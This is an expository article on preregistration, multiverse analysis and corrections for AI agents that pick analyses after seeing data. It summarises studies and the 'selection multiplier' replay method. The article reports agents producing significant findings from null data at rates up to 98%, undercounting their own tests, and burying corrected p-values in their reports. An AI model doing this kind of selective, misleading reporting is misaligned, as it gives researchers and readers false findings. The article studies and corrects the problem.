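Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan with a public registry before seeing the data. For a multiverse analysis, the plan has to list the forks and options, the combinations to leave out, the summary, the test and any weights. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) recommends registering "the multiverse itself" and a rule for combining the results, then reporting every result from the registered set.

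According to *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses*, defining the set of specifications is demanding, and published studies often document the reasons for their choices poorly. SMART, a web app from the German research programme on replicability META-REP, guides researchers through defining the set and recording why each option belongs in it.

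A registry entry is evidence of when somebody filed a plan, but not of what they did beforehand. If the data are already public, a researcher could have an agent run the analyses first and then register the ones that worked. On a registration form hosted by TU Eindhoven, researchers can state how early they are registering, and they could truthfully choose "prior to any human observation of the data" even if an agent had already analysed the data.

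Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their trial runs and attest that data collection hasn't begun. A dishonest researcher could still lie, but the lie would be on record. Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits the search. That seems right, but the low cost also makes the requirement easier to evade.

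Registration is most convincing when nobody could have run the analyses beforehand. This is the case for the next wave of a survey, which doesn't exist yet, and for a confidential dataset whose keeper refuses access until the plan is registered. The keeper could also release a random half of the data for building the set of specifications and hold back the other half for the test. Halving the sample makes standard errors about 41% larger, so this suits large datasets best.

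Someone who builds the set without opening a well-known dataset may still know its results from published work, and so may a model. In *Inference after coding agents*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly analysed the data from a famous minimum-wage study and mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs.

### Experiments on AI models

Registration is especially difficult for experiments in which an AI model is the subject, such as tests of whether a model shows a human bias. Researchers can rerun these experiments at any time, and they have far more choices to make than in a survey analysis. Vaccaro catalogues them from the choice of model to the final report. These are some of the main forks:

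| Fork | Typical options | How a researcher could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any release from any company | Switch versions after seeing the first results |
| Prompt | Wording, order of instructions, worked examples | Rephrase until the expected result appears |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed | Adjust them until the responses fit |
| Inference budget | Limits on tokens, turns or time | Give one condition more room to think |
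| Refusals | Retry, exclude, or count as an answer | Pick the rule that helps the hypothesis |
| Grader | Human coding, fixed rules, or another model with its own prompt | Change the scoring after reading the answers |
| Metric | Accuracy, win rate, rubric score | Test many and report the best |

To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of later estimates to shift towards an initial number. The test had 2,430 specifications, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a neutral value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

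Some of this spread arises because the estimands differ. One model may be prone to anchoring and another not, in which case their results don't conflict. The danger is that selective reporting can look thorough. A paper that found anchoring "in three different models" would sound robust, but there are 84 ways to choose three models from nine.

The usual method of building a set also fails for prompts, because nobody can list them all, so covering them has no clear meaning. A ten-sentence prompt with two acceptable wordings for each sentence has 1,024 versions. In an ordinary multiverse analysis, the builder would drop most of these as redundant. But small changes in wording or format can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the builder can't tell in advance which ones are redundant.

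As a practical substitute, a researcher could register a procedure for producing prompts. The registration would name the model that will write the paraphrases, its instructions, the number to draw and a check for each paraphrase, and the researcher would use every paraphrase that passes. The results would describe the prompts this procedure can produce rather than all reasonable prompts. The researcher has to fix the procedure before anyone sees how the tested model responds, which is hard to prove when the model is already available.

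### Preregistering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to limit p-hacking in research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it along with a precise rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model doesn't exist at the time of registration, nobody can have tuned a prompt to it beforehand.

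The researchers evaluated the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans, as human-written or AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the second day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, or configurations, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

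On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the first qualifying model released after that date. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks when a simulated cheat chose the configuration strategically, and at least half when only one company's models qualified.

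Chance alone could explain many of the diary hacks, which weakens them as evidence. A model guessing at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Across all configurations and models, 24% of valid results reached the 53% threshold. After a successful hack, 27% reached it again on the next model, which is hardly more. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of those configurations probably had an effect that carried over to the next model.

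The protocol would be useful even if every hack worked by luck, because it allows the researcher only one draw. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not have the same benefit, because four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that worked as a hack, and the researcher could have searched for it. The wait is short, with a median of about ten days for someone who registers on a random date.

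When the researchers built a real difference into the diary data, the next model detected it again about as often as the same model did. But if the model is the subject of the study rather than the instrument, a failure on the next model could mean either that the original result was a fluke or that the new model really behaves differently. Testing a model's successor therefore can't establish whether the original model is biased.

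Thomas and colleagues use the relocation argument to reject the usual alternative of reporting stability across several specifications. But their protocol suits a multiverse analysis, because a researcher could register a set of prompts and settings for the next model as easily as a single combination.

### The selection multiplier

Most analyses by AI agents have no registered plan, and a model that chooses its method after looking at the data violates the assumption behind the usual p-value. To measure how serious this violation is, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, in *Inference after coding agents*, simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and set every effect to zero. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, sample and regression details.

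GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. The methods were sound. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on fresh data without effects, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The false positives came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to run the test.

The correction starts from what a p-value promises. If there is no effect and the analyst fixed the analysis in advance, the p-value is at or below any number *u* with probability *u*. After selection, what matters is the same probability among only those datasets on which the agent chooses this analysis. By Bayes' rule,

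Pr(*p* ≤ *u*, given that the agent chose it) = *u* × Pr(agent chooses it, given *p* ≤ *u*) / Pr(agent chooses it)

The fraction after *u* is the selection multiplier, λ(*u*). It is the agent's probability of choosing the analysis when the p-value looks this favourable, divided by its overall probability of choosing that analysis. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times its multiplier, *p* × λ(*p*). A multiplier of 1 means that the choice didn't depend on the result, so the p-value needs no correction, while a multiplier of 3 turns a p-value of 0.02 into 0.06.

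In an example from the paper, an agent has two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value. Otherwise it reports the second. If there is no effect, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time overall. When *p* is at most *u*, the average of 1 − *p* is 1 − *u*/2. The multiplier is therefore (1 − *u*/2)/(1/2), or 2 − *u*, and the corrected p-value is

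*p* × (2 − *p*) = 2*p* − *p*²

A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which is also the error rate from picking the better of two independent sets. The two match because the example uses the same rule. An agent that always reports the smaller of two independent p-values would report a first value of *p* whenever the second exceeded it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*.

### Replaying the agent

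No one knows a real agent's selection rule, but an agent can start again from the same instructions on different data, which a human analyst can't do without remembering the first attempt. Gunsilius and his co-authors use this to estimate the multiplier:

1. Keep the agent's prompt, its settings, its code and the reported p-value.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size.
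3. Run the saved code on every subsample. Sort the subsamples into those with a p-value at or below the reported one and those with a higher one.
4. Start a fresh agent on a number of subsamples from each group and let it choose its own analysis.
5. Ask each agent to state its model and hypothesis, and then whether they match the original's.

Let *a* be the share of matches in the favourable group and *b* the share in the other group. With a reported p-value of *u*, the corrected one is

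*u* × *a* / (*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*)

The denominator is the agent's overall probability of choosing the analysis if there were no effect, because a fraction *u* of datasets would then be favourable.

GPT-6-Luna's finding about immigration and support for the unemployed had a p-value of 0.0123. The agent had tried all six survey questions and picked the one with the clearest negative estimate, though it noted in its log that this was only a check on breadth. The researchers reran the agent on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of the other 500 (6.4%). Correcting for this selection raises the p-value to about 0.030, so the finding is still significant.

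On the minimum-wage data, the agent's p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052 after allowing for the limited number of replays. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data, and did not lead with the most significant of the roughly 30 results it had looked at. But it reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so a multiplier near 1 on one dataset does not guarantee the same on another.

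The correction worked well in the simulations, which all used GPT-6-Luna. A result counted as significant after replay only if the upper bound on its corrected p-value was below 0.05.

| Data | Significant as reported | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effects | 98% | 5% |
| Three published studies with a sham treatment | 97% | 6% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 50% |
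| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 88% |

A test of employment fixed in advance would have detected the two real effects 79% and 99% of the time. Much of the power is lost because the analysis wasn't planned, so the same data have to be used both to choose the test and to carry it out.

Replay can also fail to give an answer. In the simulated trials without effects, agents chose the original analysis again in 10% of favourable subsamples and only 0.3% of the others. For 19 of 99 analyses there were no matches, and the researchers treated these as not significant. The results in the first row took 640 replays per analysis. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, checking a single p-value would cost about $1,075.

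### Why an agent's own correction fails

Agents often try to correct for their own searching. The simplest method, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and Holm's method does the same to the smallest p-value. Either works if the analyst fixes the list of tests in advance. The list has to include every analysis the agent might have reported on any data, including those it didn't run because it chose others after seeing these data.

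When agents correct for multiple testing, they count only the tests they happened to run. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 on subsamples of the same data, and from 12 to 1,252 in runs on the full data with a shuffled treatment. Agents reported 129 distinct analyses across the replays, so the list of 26 was too short for a valid correction, although it was long enough to make the result non-significant. A list of 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053 because it accounts for how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on the data, regardless of the length of the list.

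Agents also rarely report the corrections prominently. In the simulated trials, none of the four agents gave the corrected p-value as its headline number, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings mentioned it in their opening. Readers of an agent-built specification set should be equally wary of the agent's claim to have adjusted for the number of specifications it tried.

### What replay takes for granted

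The correction depends on several conditions, some of which a builder could break without leaving a trace:

- **The prompt stays the same.** If a person reads the first answer, rewrites the prompt and tries again, replaying the final prompt misses that selection completely.
- **The agents report truthfully.** Each one has to describe its analysis correctly and recognize a match. The researchers had a stronger model check the matches on the minimum-wage data.
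- **The units are independent.** The subsamples must consist of whole units, such as countries with all their respondents. Time series and spatial data are outside the method's scope.
- **Selection is stable.** The agent must respond to results in much the same way on small samples as on the full data.
- **The analysis recurs.** An agent that almost never makes the same choice twice gives too few matches to work with.

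Stability is the hardest of these to check. An effect that measures three standard errors in the full sample measures only about one in a subsample a tenth of the size. If the agent chose its analysis because some rival effect looked strong, that effect may be too weak to detect in the subsamples. In that case, the estimated multiplier will be wrong however many replays the researcher runs.

The subsamples still need to be small, because the original dataset led the agent to this analysis, and larger subsamples would keep more of the features that made the analysis attractive. The mathematical guarantee is loose at practical sizes. If the agent would choose an analysis in 10% of fresh datasets and each subsample contains a tenth of the data, the bound guarantees only that the estimated chance of selection is within 34 percentage points of the true chance. The case for the method at these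 sizes therefore depends mainly on the simulations.

Repeating the check also requires the same model, because a newer one would have its own multiplier, but companies withdraw old versions.

### Replaying a whole specification set

Gunsilius and his co-authors tested the method on single analyses. The formula would also apply to a specification set if the p-value came from a joint test and a match meant that the fresh agent had built the same set. But exact matches would be rare. If an agent had an 80% chance of making the same decision at each of ten forks, it would rebuild the whole set about 11% of the time. With a 50% chance at each fork, it would do so about 0.1% of the time.

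Counting similar sets as matches would raise these numbers but weaken the correction. Two sets might both use immigrant flow and fixed effects but have different joint p-values because one includes an extra outcome. If the agent added that outcome because of the results, counting the two sets as a match would hide the choice that the correction is meant to account for.

A more promising approach is to include the agent's construction of the set in the permutation test. The researcher would have a fresh agent build a new set for each shuffled dataset, rather than run one fixed set on all of them, and then compare the joint result from the real data with those from the shuffled data. Selective construction could then inflate the shuffled results just as it could the real one, and no one would have to decide whether two sets match. With 199 shuffles at $1.68 a run, this would cost about $334.

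In the persona experiment on shuffled immigration data, agents with opposed beliefs still reported opposed findings when there was nothing to find. This suggests why rebuilding the set matters, since a test that shuffled the data but kept the original set would not have accounted for some of the agents' searching. The extended test would still need a randomly assigned treatment, or a good substitute, and an agent that couldn't tell shuffled data from real data. It could show only that there is an effect somewhere in the set.

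Neither version would detect a tilt that doesn't depend on the results, such as GPT-5.2's tendency to use trend regressions in the finance comparison. An agent that builds the same one-sided set on every dataset has a selection multiplier of 1, so its p-value needs no correction.
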